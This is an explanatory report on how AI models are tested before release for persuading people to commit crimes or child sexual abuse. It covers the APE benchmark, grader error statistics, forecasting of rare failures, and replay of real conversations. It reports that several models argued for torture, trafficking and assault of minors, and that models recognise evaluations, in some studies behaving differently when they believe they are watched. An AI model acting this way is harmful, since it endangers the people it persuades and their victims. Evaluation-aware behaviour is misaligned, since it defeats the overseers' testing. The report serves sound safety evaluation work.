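# Pre-release testing of AI models for persuasion to crime and child sexual abuse

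## What is tested before a model is released, and for which harms

Pre-release testing, or pre-deployment testing, is any test of an AI model's behaviour before the public can use that version of the model. Developers run most of these tests themselves and publish some of the results. In 2025, *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) found that many leading chatbots would try to talk a person into crimes that the same chatbots refused to help with directly. This made it urgent to know whether the tests reliably catch a model that will argue a person into crime or child sexual abuse, or that will help to make abuse material.

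A model can refuse every request for direct help with a harmful act, such as explaining how to carry it out, and still write a speech that recruits someone else to commit it. Asking for direct help is the obvious way to test whether a model refuses, but a developer who ran only that test would find no failures in such a model.

### From training to release

A chatbot runs on a neural network, a program that turns input into output using billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that it learns from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, divides the development of such a model into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product.

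Developers first gather and filter the data. In the summary of training content it published under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it used more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text and more than a billion images to train its model GPT-6 Astra. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips adjust the network's weights until it has learned the patterns in this data. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any text, but little in its training so far has taught it to refuse requests.

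Models learn to refuse requests during post-training. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case good replies. They then reward replies that human raters prefer and penalise those the raters dislike. In adversarial training, they add requests that people have designed to get round the refusals, so that the model learns to refuse those too. The model learns from examples rather than looking up a written rule, so developers cannot tell from the training alone whether it will also refuse kinds of request that the examples left out, and they have to test it.

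Developers start testing a model well before release. According to Bengio and colleagues, they typically alternate between post-training and tests until the results meet their specifications. A model therefore goes through many versions before release, and a test result strictly applies only to the version tested.

Next the developer builds the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. The product usually includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and may include filters that block harmful requests or replies. The same model can behave differently in the developer's own app than when an outside company reaches it through an API (a connection for other people's software) and writes its own system prompt. Sound tests of the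 model alone and of the app can therefore give different results.

A developer may release a model to a small group first, offer it to everyone through an app or API, or publish it as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and alter. After release, developers watch how people use the model, and what they learn can inform the next round of tests. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra partly on difficult requests drawn from real use of its products.

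### Who runs the tests

Developers do most of the testing before a model is released. They usually describe it publicly in a system card, a long document issued with the model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on repeated evaluations during training, external testing and how the company makes release decisions. OpenAI says that its own staff, outsiders and automated attackers all tested GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. It also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked.

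Outside groups test models by invitation. According to Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether Claude Fable 5.1 could speed up AI research. FAR.AI, the research non-profit where Kowal works, says in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that before an OpenAI model was released, it tested the model's safeguards against misuse for chemical, biological and similar weapons. Some companies also hire commercial contractors.

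Governments are also increasingly involved in testing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). That summer the White House added a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking capabilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Under the executive order behind it, participating developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them (Mingyan Liu, 2026, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Federation of American Scientists). Britain's AI Security Institute issued technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in how developers train and evaluate their most advanced models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines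 priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). New York also wants its state research centre to check companies' work (Shanklin, 2026, *New York will independently test AI models*).

The two American federal programmes concern national security, one covering hacking and the other a wider set of security risks. Persuading someone to commit an ordinary crime and having a sexual conversation with a child are both far from that purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises AI safety claims for still relying entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, given CAISI's work, but it seems close to right for persuasion and child safety.

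Companies also decide which dangers deserve a formal commitment. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, which sets out how the company will manage risks as its models improve. Weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI systems recur in these documents. Coverage of other harms varies. Cohere names child sexual exploitation as a form of malicious use, and G42 includes "advanced manipulation". Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks give less emphasis to non-consensual intimate imagery, which is closely related to child sexual abuse imagery, than to other prominent risks. A developer may test for a harm that its framework leaves out, and child safety often appears in system cards instead.

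### Three harms that need different tests

Persuasion to commit abuse, unsafe chats with children and abuse images need separate tests, though people tend to discuss them together as child safety or crime.

Persuasion towards crime or abuse means that a model produces arguments intended to convince an adult to commit a crime, including child abuse. For example, someone might tell a chatbot to message a colleague until the colleague agrees to falsify an insurance claim. The messages may contain no instructions for fraud, so a filter that looks for dangerous know-how could miss them. A tester has to read the exchange and judge what the messages are meant to achieve. FAR.AI's later study, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, covers topics of this kind, including radicalisation and child sexual abuse.

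Sexual or grooming-like conversation with a minor is a different failure, because here the child is the user. (Grooming is building a child's trust in order to abuse them.) For example, a companion app's character might continue a romantic role-play after the user has mentioned being in seventh grade. Nobody has asked for persuasion, and the same conversation with an adult might break no rule. The tester needs to find out whether the system detects signs that the user is a minor and changes its behavior, perhaps forty messages into a chat. OpenAI sets separate boundaries for users under 18, and a test that simulates only adult users would not test those boundaries.

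The remaining harm is the production of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), chiefly images. A system that can edit pictures should block a request to sexualise an ordinary photograph of a child. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which works to get such images off the internet, explains in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that AI-generated abuse images indistinguishable from real photographs have the same legal status as photographs in the UK. A tester who breaks the safeguards may therefore have created illegal material. For this reason, *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the Technology Coalition, an industry body for child protection online, has companies test with lawful content and scenarios instead.

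A user, or a company that builds a product on a model, can instruct it to persuade other people. A model can also push its own user towards harm without being instructed to, for instance by encouraging a user who is angry at an employer to steal from the till. Kowal and colleagues test explicit instructions, and they note that this differs from covert influence, such as an AI system slowly building up a user's trust in pursuit of some aim of its own. Instructed persuasion is easier to test, since a tester can give the instruction and see how the model responds. Unprompted influence may show up only in long conversations and only with some users, so a good result on instructed persuasion is weak evidence that a model won't push users towards harm unprompted.

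### Capability, propensity and two ways of testing

A capability is something a model can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a propensity as what a model tends to do. For persuasion, the capability is how far the model's arguments change people's minds, and the propensity is how often the model starts arguing. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), evaluation has mostly concerned capabilities, and the theory of how to measure them is more developed than it is for propensities.

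Kowal and colleagues test a model's propensity to attempt persuasion. They count any content as an attempt if its apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The attempt rate is the share of test conversations that contain an attempt. They ignore success because an argument that fails to persuade one person may persuade another, and a model can send it to a great many people at almost no cost. Researchers also cannot ethically measure success by trying to talk real people into terrorism.

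People may want a chatbot that argues hard for giving up smoking, so a high propensity to persuade is not in itself a fault. Standard capability models compare a test-taker's ability with the difficulty of each question, and more ability is always better. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* instead assigns each test item an acceptable interval and scores the model's response against it, which allows for too much of a tendency as well as too little. For incitement to crime, the acceptable amount is presumably zero, so it is enough to measure how often the model attempts it, provided that the tester also checks whether the model still argues for harmless things.

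The distinction also affects what outsiders' tests can show. NIST explains that developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see the full extent of what it can do. Those versions make sense for testing hacking, but they would be the wrong ones for testing whether the public model refuses to recruit for a violent group, because the developer has weakened or removed the safeguards that make it refuse.

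Testers can measure either property with a benchmark or by red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed scoring rule. It lets testers compare different models or successive versions of the same model, and it is easy to repeat, especially when a grader model (a second AI model) labels the replies as attempts or refusals. However, it covers only what its makers thought of. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave, changing their approach based on how it responds. People are better at finding new kinds of attack, while programs can try far more attacks.

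Red-team results are hard to interpret as failure rates. The Technology Coalition gives the example of 500 harmful outputs, which would be half of 1,000 attempts but only 0.005% of 10 million. A team that reports more failures than last year may simply have become better at finding them.

### What it means to catch a behaviour

Pre-release testing catches a harmful behaviour when three conditions hold:

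1. A test for the behaviour exists, and somebody runs it before release.
2. The test shows the behaviour when the behaviour is present.
3. The result changes the release.

It does so reliably if the conditions hold for most developers and most model versions, and not just in a few well-run cases. Each condition depends on the one before it, so the chance of a catch is a product:

P(catch) = P(test is run) × P(behaviour shows, given the test) × P(release changes, given that it shows)

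If, for illustration, each factor were 0.8, their product would be about 0.51, and testing would miss nearly half of the harmful behaviours even though each step usually worked.

The first condition depends partly on coverage, the extent to which a test includes the kinds of request that will occur in use. A test made up only of direct requests for help does not cover persuasion, however many thousands of requests it contains. When a suitable test misses the behaviour, the result is a false negative. The tester may have tried too few wordings, stopped the conversation too early, or used a grader that mislabelled the replies.

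The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because publishing a result can seem like the end of the work. A developer can respond to a bad result by retraining the model, adding a filter, limiting who gets access or holding the model back. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the large increase in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. Smaller changes also count, but they may not protect everyone. By the time Anthropic reported child-safety issues with a later model, Mythos 5, it had dealt with most of them by updating the system prompt of its claude.ai app, and it left retraining for future releases. That update does not automatically protect people who use the same model in another company's product.

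Some developers commit in advance to a release gate, a rule that blocks release if a test result is too bad. Without one, the people who want to release the model also decide which results are bad enough to stop it, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking such decisions before release. Fixing a flaw in the week after launch is still useful, but it does not count as a success for pre-release testing because the public has already had the flawed version. With an open-weight model, even a later fix may do little, since the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

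## What a passed test can and cannot rule out

A model that refuses all 100 test requests to talk someone into a crime might still comply with the next one. The result puts a loose upper limit on how often the model fails, and that limit holds only if the test requests resemble those that users will send.

### The limit from a test with no failures

Let p be the model's failure rate, meaning the chance that it gives a harmful reply to a random prompt of the kind in the test. The model passes one prompt with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest p that remains is the 95% upper limit:

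(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 prompts, the limit is about 3%. With 75,000 prompts, the number used in one outside test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the limit would be about 1 in 25,000.

| Prompts, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows per million relevant requests |
|---|---|---|
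| 50 | 5.8% | about 58,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | about 3,000 |
| 75,000 | 0.004% | about 40 |

The last column gives the largest number of failures consistent with a clean result, not the number to expect. The true number could be zero, but a clean result alone can't establish that.

The formula also requires independent prompts. Testers often write one scenario and reword it many times, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others. Suppose the 75,000 prompts were really 1,500 scenarios with 50 wordings each. If the model treated all wordings of a scenario alike, the test would contain only 1,500 independent trials, and the limit would be 1 in 500, or 2,000 failures per million requests. Usually the wordings are only partly alike. For m wordings per scenario with correlation ρ between their results, the effective number of prompts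 is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.1 would cut 75,000 prompts to about 12,700 and make the limit six times weaker.

When a test finds failures, testers can account for related prompts by resampling whole groups of them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples whole papers instead of single pairs of comments to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. Resampling doesn't help after a clean test, because every resample of a set with no failures also has no failures. It is then safest to use the number of scenarios in the formula instead of the number of prompts.

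### Why coverage can matter more than size

Imagine a set of 10,000 harmful prompts, of which 9,950 ask for direct help and 50 ask for persuasion. A model refuses all the direct-help requests but fails 90% of the persuasion prompts. It fails 45 times in total, so its overall failure rate is

0.995 × 0% + 0.005 × 90% = 0.45%

A reader who sees only "99.55% safe" would think the model was excellent. Doubling the test set in the same proportions would give 90 failures in 20,000 prompts, the same 0.45% failure rate. The 50 persuasion prompts alone would have tested persuasion much better than the full 10,000 with a single score. The example is hypothetical, but Kowal and colleagues found models with this general pattern.

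The remedy is to report results by category. A result of 45 failures out of 50 is alarming even with so few prompts, since the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 78% to 97%. Reporting by category also shows which categories have too few prompts. If the model had passed all 50, the developer could rule out only failure rates above 5.8%, and the model would have to pass about 300 persuasion prompts without a failure to lower that limit to 1%. The categories need to be fairly narrow, because a single "persuasion" score that combines insurance fraud with child sexual abuse could hide a failure in the same way.

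Testers can't report results for a category of failure they didn't think to test. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, the company saw new kinds of failure that its existing pre-release tests had not captured during limited internal use of a long-running model. It paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, and concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

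### When the grader makes mistakes

A grader model's mistakes shift the measured rate. Two numbers describe how accurate a grader is. Sensitivity (Se) is the chance that it flags a real persuasion attempt, and specificity (Sp) is the chance that it passes a harmless reply. If the true attempt rate is θ, the grader will on average flag a share

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

The first term counts real attempts that the grader catches, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to grader models:

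θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 for GPT-5.4 on the paper's labelling task. Suppose a persuasion grader were equally accurate and flagged 50 of 1,000 replies, or 5%. The corrected rate would be (0.05 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.839, or about 2%, so more than half of the flags would be false alarms. A model that never attempted persuasion would still get about 32 flags in 1,000 replies.

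Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect grader makes low rates look too high and high rates look too low. This grader underestimates rates above about 20%. If a model attempted persuasion in 90% of conversations, the measured rate would be only 79%.

The correction depends on the grader's accuracy, which testers estimate by comparing its labels with human labels on a smaller calibration set. The specificity of 0.968 comes from 3 errors on 94 items, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 9%. In the worked case, the true attempt rate would then be anywhere from zero to about 5%. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. They also recommend dividing the human labelling unevenly between the two kinds of reply. If attempts are rare, most of the labelling should go to harmless replies,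 because false alarms then cause most of the uncertainty.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small, as it is with a weak grader. With sensitivity 0.6 and specificity 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so a change of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. The correction also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test as on the calibration set. A grader whose calibration set contained only open political argument might miss a friendly message that slowly normalises abuse, and the formula would not reveal this.

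### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

A clean test still contains information about how close the model came to failing. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a prompt that produced a refusal might produce a harmful reply one time in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures at a larger scale. Their method has four steps:

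1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability q that the model produces the harmful output.
2. Convert q to a score, −log(−log q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare it is.
4. Extend the line to estimate the score of, say, the worst prompt in 90,000.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other rare maxima, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line. To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from only 900, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes and models in their main experiment, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some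 of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. Persuasion can't be reduced to one sentence, so a tester would have to sample many replies to each prompt and grade them all.

The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that if the test set lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in use, the line describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. A test of direct-help requests would therefore give a poor forecast for persuasion, however carefully the line was fitted. Even when they randomly split one set of real user prompts marked as toxic,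 the method underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low. They propose fine-tuning models to make such forecasts more accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but typically by a factor of only about 3 on the toxic prompts.

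Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) focus on replies rather than prompts in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent each of 313 plainly harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five fairly small open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when each was sent once, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when each was sent 10,000 times. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. This matters because a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

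Repeated sampling magnifies grader errors, though. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would by itself mark about 63% of requests as failures. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the grader made such errors less often, at least on Olmo's replies.

To avoid generating 10,000 replies per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They adjust the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, which produces harmful replies more often. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version, then average the weights over all the samples. The resulting estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Developers can use this method before release, but outsiders who can only send prompts can't. Schwarzer and Niekum say that deliberately causing many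 severe failures may be dangerous. Generating abuse images this way could also be illegal.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a new model on what users have already asked, rather than guess what they will ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. A grader then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check the predictions.

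They finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after the model's release because they had improved the method in the meantime, but they did so before looking at the outcomes. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for the categories closest to crime and child abuse.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
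| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

For sexual content involving minors, the method correctly predicted an increase but missed most of it. In general, it predicted the direction of changes better than their size. Across three releases, disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases, and the method got the direction right in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts got 7 right. Passing that older set can also be misleading. All four models scored 0.0% unsafe on extremism, but the measured rate in real use rose to 4.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.4.

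Replay did less well at forecasting actual rates. It beat the assumption that nothing would change in 11 of 20 categories, and on average it was no better. Its largest error was a factor of 21, for a habit of using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between their replay system and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The same kind of grader labelled both the forecasts and the outcomes, so agreement between the two doesn't prove that either is correct. The extremism rate was 4.6 per 100,000, so one false alarm in about 22,000 replies would be enough to produce all of it.

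The 20 categories don't include persuasion to crime. Some of it presumably falls under extremism, which covers recruitment, or the two wrongdoing categories, which cover compliance with requests about illegal conduct, but these results don't give a rate for it. The sample also leaves out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and all API traffic. A person seeking illegal content may well prefer a temporary chat, and someone sending persuasive messages to thousands of people would probably use the API. Without attachments, the replay also can't test how a model responds to an uploaded photograph of a child.

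Replaying logged conversations also gives little evidence about rare requests. If one conversation in 100,000 asks for persuasion to commit abuse, a replay of a million conversations will contain about ten such requests. Even if the model refuses all ten, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 26% on its failure rate for them. A developer could search its logs for more of these requests, replay them separately, and weight the results by how common the requests are.

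Outside researchers don't have these logs. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough for a rough check.

### When the model recognises the test

Every method so far assumes that the model responds to a test prompt as it would to the same prompt from a user. If it can tell them apart, it may refuse in the test and comply after release. A clean result then puts an upper bound on the failure rate in tests but not in use, however large n is.

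Models are good at telling tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real traffic. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. A model's score was how often it ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family.

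Developers' system cards report the same trend. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites a UK AI Security Institute finding, reported in the Claude Opus 4.6 card, that the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. The newer model disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so reading a model's stated reasoning will miss most cases. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that developers use different measures, which makes companies hard to compare.

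The tests in Williams and colleagues' comparison covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding, mathematics and question answering, but not persuasion or child safety. Li and colleagues included StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that mostly tests refusals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified it as a test at least 90% of the time on every question they asked the model. A short, blunt instruction to argue for a crime probably looks just as artificial, but these figures don't show how often models recognise persuasion or child-safety tests.

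A model may recognise a test without acting on that knowledge, and the evidence on whether models do act on it is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and decreased when they added it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave worse if it concludes that nothing in the simulation has real consequences. A persuasion test could therefore overstate the problem if the model reasons that there is no real person to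 persuade.

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real traffic. However, the earlier replies in a replayed conversation come from a different model, and Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that wrote a conversation affects whether other models take it for a test. Regenerating up to nine of the final messages did not remove this effect. Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity to suppress its recognition of tests, then check whether it still refuses. For persuasion to abuse, they may need both methods, because real examples are scarce and newly written ones may look like tests.

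## Simulated conversations that measure whether a model tries to persuade

Real requests for persuasion to crime are scarce, so researchers write their own and have a second AI model play the person being persuaded. Kowal and colleagues built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) this way. Tests with APE showed that many chatbots would argue for crimes they refused to help with.

### How APE works

APE contains 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories.

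| Category | What the statements claim or urge |
|---|---|
| Benign fact | Something true and harmless, such as that light travels faster than sound |
| Benign opinion | A matter of taste, such as that cake is better than pie |
| Controversial | One side of a disputed public question |
| Conspiracy | A secret plot, such as companies causing Ebola outbreaks |
| Undermining control | Getting round rules, safeguards or human control of AI |
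| Plainly harmful | Serious crimes against other people |

The plainly harmful statements fall into five subcategories: physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors, and torture. AI models wrote the statements, and Kowal and colleagues checked them by hand. Ordinary models tend to refuse to write the harmful ones, so the researchers used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o they had trained not to refuse. Because no statement comes from a real user, a 30% attempt rate on APE doesn't mean that 30% of such requests would succeed in real use.

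For each statement, the test runs as follows:

1. The program picks how strongly the simulated person believes the statement at the start, at random from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100.
2. A second model, normally GPT-4o, plays this person and writes an opening message that explains their doubts.
3. The model under test, which has instructions to persuade the person, replies. The instructions describe the exchange as research on persuasion and urge the model to argue as if its life depended on it.
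4. A grader model, also GPT-4o, decides whether the reply contains any attempt to persuade, whether or not it would work.
5. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, separately checks whether the reply is an explicit refusal.
6. The simulated person answers, and the cycle repeats until the model under test has replied three times.

A reply can therefore count as an attempt, a refusal or neither. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B often answered harmful statements without refusing or arguing for them. In one conversation about exploiting children, it argued for studying offenders' methods to protect children. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded that reply as a failure.

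APE's main results come from the first reply. When Kowal and colleagues ran conversations for ten rounds, persuasion attempts became less common because the two models strayed from the topic, so the researchers settled on three rounds. APE therefore can't show what a model would do forty messages into a conversation.

### What the 2025 tests found

Kowal and colleagues tested twelve models available in mid-2025. All argued for the benign statements, and most also argued for nearly every conspiracy theory and controversial opinion. The main exceptions were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused some requests in both categories.

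The models differed much more on the plainly harmful statements. GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash argued for most kinds of crime, and GPT-4o did so more than half the time. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3, o4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B almost always refused to argue for crimes such as trafficking and torture. GPT-4.1 refused to argue for human trafficking, but argued for physical violence more than 15% of the time.

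The developer's name was a poor predictor of whether a model would comply. OpenAI's models ranged from near-total refusal to near-total compliance, and Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as part of the same generation. A developer therefore can't assume that a good result for one model applies to its other models.

For GPT-4o, Kowal and colleagues give a full breakdown by subcategory.

| Subject | Attempt | Refusal | Neither |
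|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Physical violence | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 32% | 1% |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Mass murder | 48% | 38% | 14% |

These attempt rates average about 69%. Elsewhere in the study, GPT-4o's overall rate on harmful statements is 59% in the main comparison and 64% in a later check. Replies vary from run to run, and with 100 statements a difference of five points is well within chance. The breakdown also seems to rest on more data than the other two figures, because its rates are not all multiples of 5%, as they would be with one reply to each of APE's 20 statements per subcategory. The safest conclusion is that GPT-4o argued for roughly 60% to 70% of the harmful statements, and that small differences between models don't mean much.

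Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples removed most of the refusals that remained.

The researchers sent an early version of their results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI's summary of the work, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), reports that the latest Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme acts than earlier versions the researchers had tested. Google had already made those earlier versions available through its API, so it fixed the problem after release.

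### The gap between helping and persuading

To compare persuasion with direct help, Kowal and colleagues rewrote the 100 harmful statements as requests from a user who wanted help with the act. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests, but in the persuasion version it argued for the same acts 59 times.

Sampling error can't explain a gap this large. With 100 refusals out of 100, the zero-failure formula gives a failure rate below about 3% for direct requests. The rate for persuasion, with 59 attempts out of 100, is between about 49% and 69%.

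The cause of the gap is less clear, because the two versions differ in more than the kind of request. In the persuasion version, the order comes from the system prompt, which also tells the model to argue hard, and the user objects to the crime. In the direct-help version, the system prompt asks only for a helpful assistant, and the user wants to commit the crime. GPT-4o may have complied partly because it gives system prompts more weight than user messages, or because a user who condemns a crime seems less dangerous than one who is planning it. A cleaner experiment would put both orders in the system prompt with equally forceful wording. Kowal and colleagues report the paired test only for GPT-4o, so the size of the gap in other models is less certain.

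Still, someone who wanted a chatbot to recruit for a violent group would probably set it up much as APE does, putting the instruction in the system prompt and having the chatbot talk to a doubtful stranger. The most likely explanation for the gap is that developers' refusal training had included many requests for help with crimes but few requests to promote them. Kowal and colleagues argue that tests of refusal had also largely overlooked incitement and radicalisation.

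### How far to trust the grader

Three researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, and Kowal and colleagues compared the majority label with the grader's. The two matched on 84% of replies overall and 77% of those on plainly harmful topics.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The grader scored 0.66 overall, which is respectable but not strong, and 0.55 on harmful topics, which matter most here. On those topics, the human labellers agreed with one another more than the grader agreed with them, scoring 0.76 on a related measure for several raters. This suggests that the grader made mistakes on replies that people found fairly clear.

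However, the sample was harder to label than APE's usual material. The researchers left out explicit refusals because they are easy to label, and deliberately included many of the rare replies that the grader had marked as "no attempt". Agreement is probably higher on a typical set of replies.

Kowal and colleagues also gave the same GPT-4o conversations to five different grader models. On harmful topics, the attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played the doubtful person instead of GPT-4o, the rate ranged from 57% to 74%. The finding that GPT-4o's attempt rate is above half therefore doesn't depend on a single grader, though all five could make the same errors, especially as three came from OpenAI. A different grader could plausibly reverse the order of two models with similar scores, such as 58% and 66%.

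The grader could not reliably measure how hard a model was trying to persuade. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at randomly chosen levels of intensity and asked the grader to identify the level. For GPT-4o, the grader was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three and 2% with a hundred, where guessing would score 1%. The persuading models may partly explain this, since they may not have been able to produce a hundred distinct levels of effort. APE can record only whether an attempt occurred, so a half-hearted paragraph in favour of grooming counts the same as a skilful one.

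### Independent reproductions

Inspect Evals' *APE* is a separate implementation of the benchmark, in an open-source collection of AI tests hosted by Britain's AI Security Institute. In March 2026, its developers ran all 600 statements on three of the original models, for one round each. The attempt rates were close to those Kowal and colleagues found.

| Model | Conspiracy | Controversial | Undermining control | Plainly harmful |
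|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 96% | 93% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 13% | 61% | 20% | 0% |

The three runs cost about $16 in total and took around 20 minutes each, so a developer would have the money and time to run APE on every version of a model before release.

Mutalib Begmuratov reproduced a smaller part of the study during a five-week training project in early 2026. Four open-weight models argued for conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of their replies. This supports the study's finding on conspiracies, but Begmuratov's full run left out the plainly harmful statements, so it did not test persuasion to crime.

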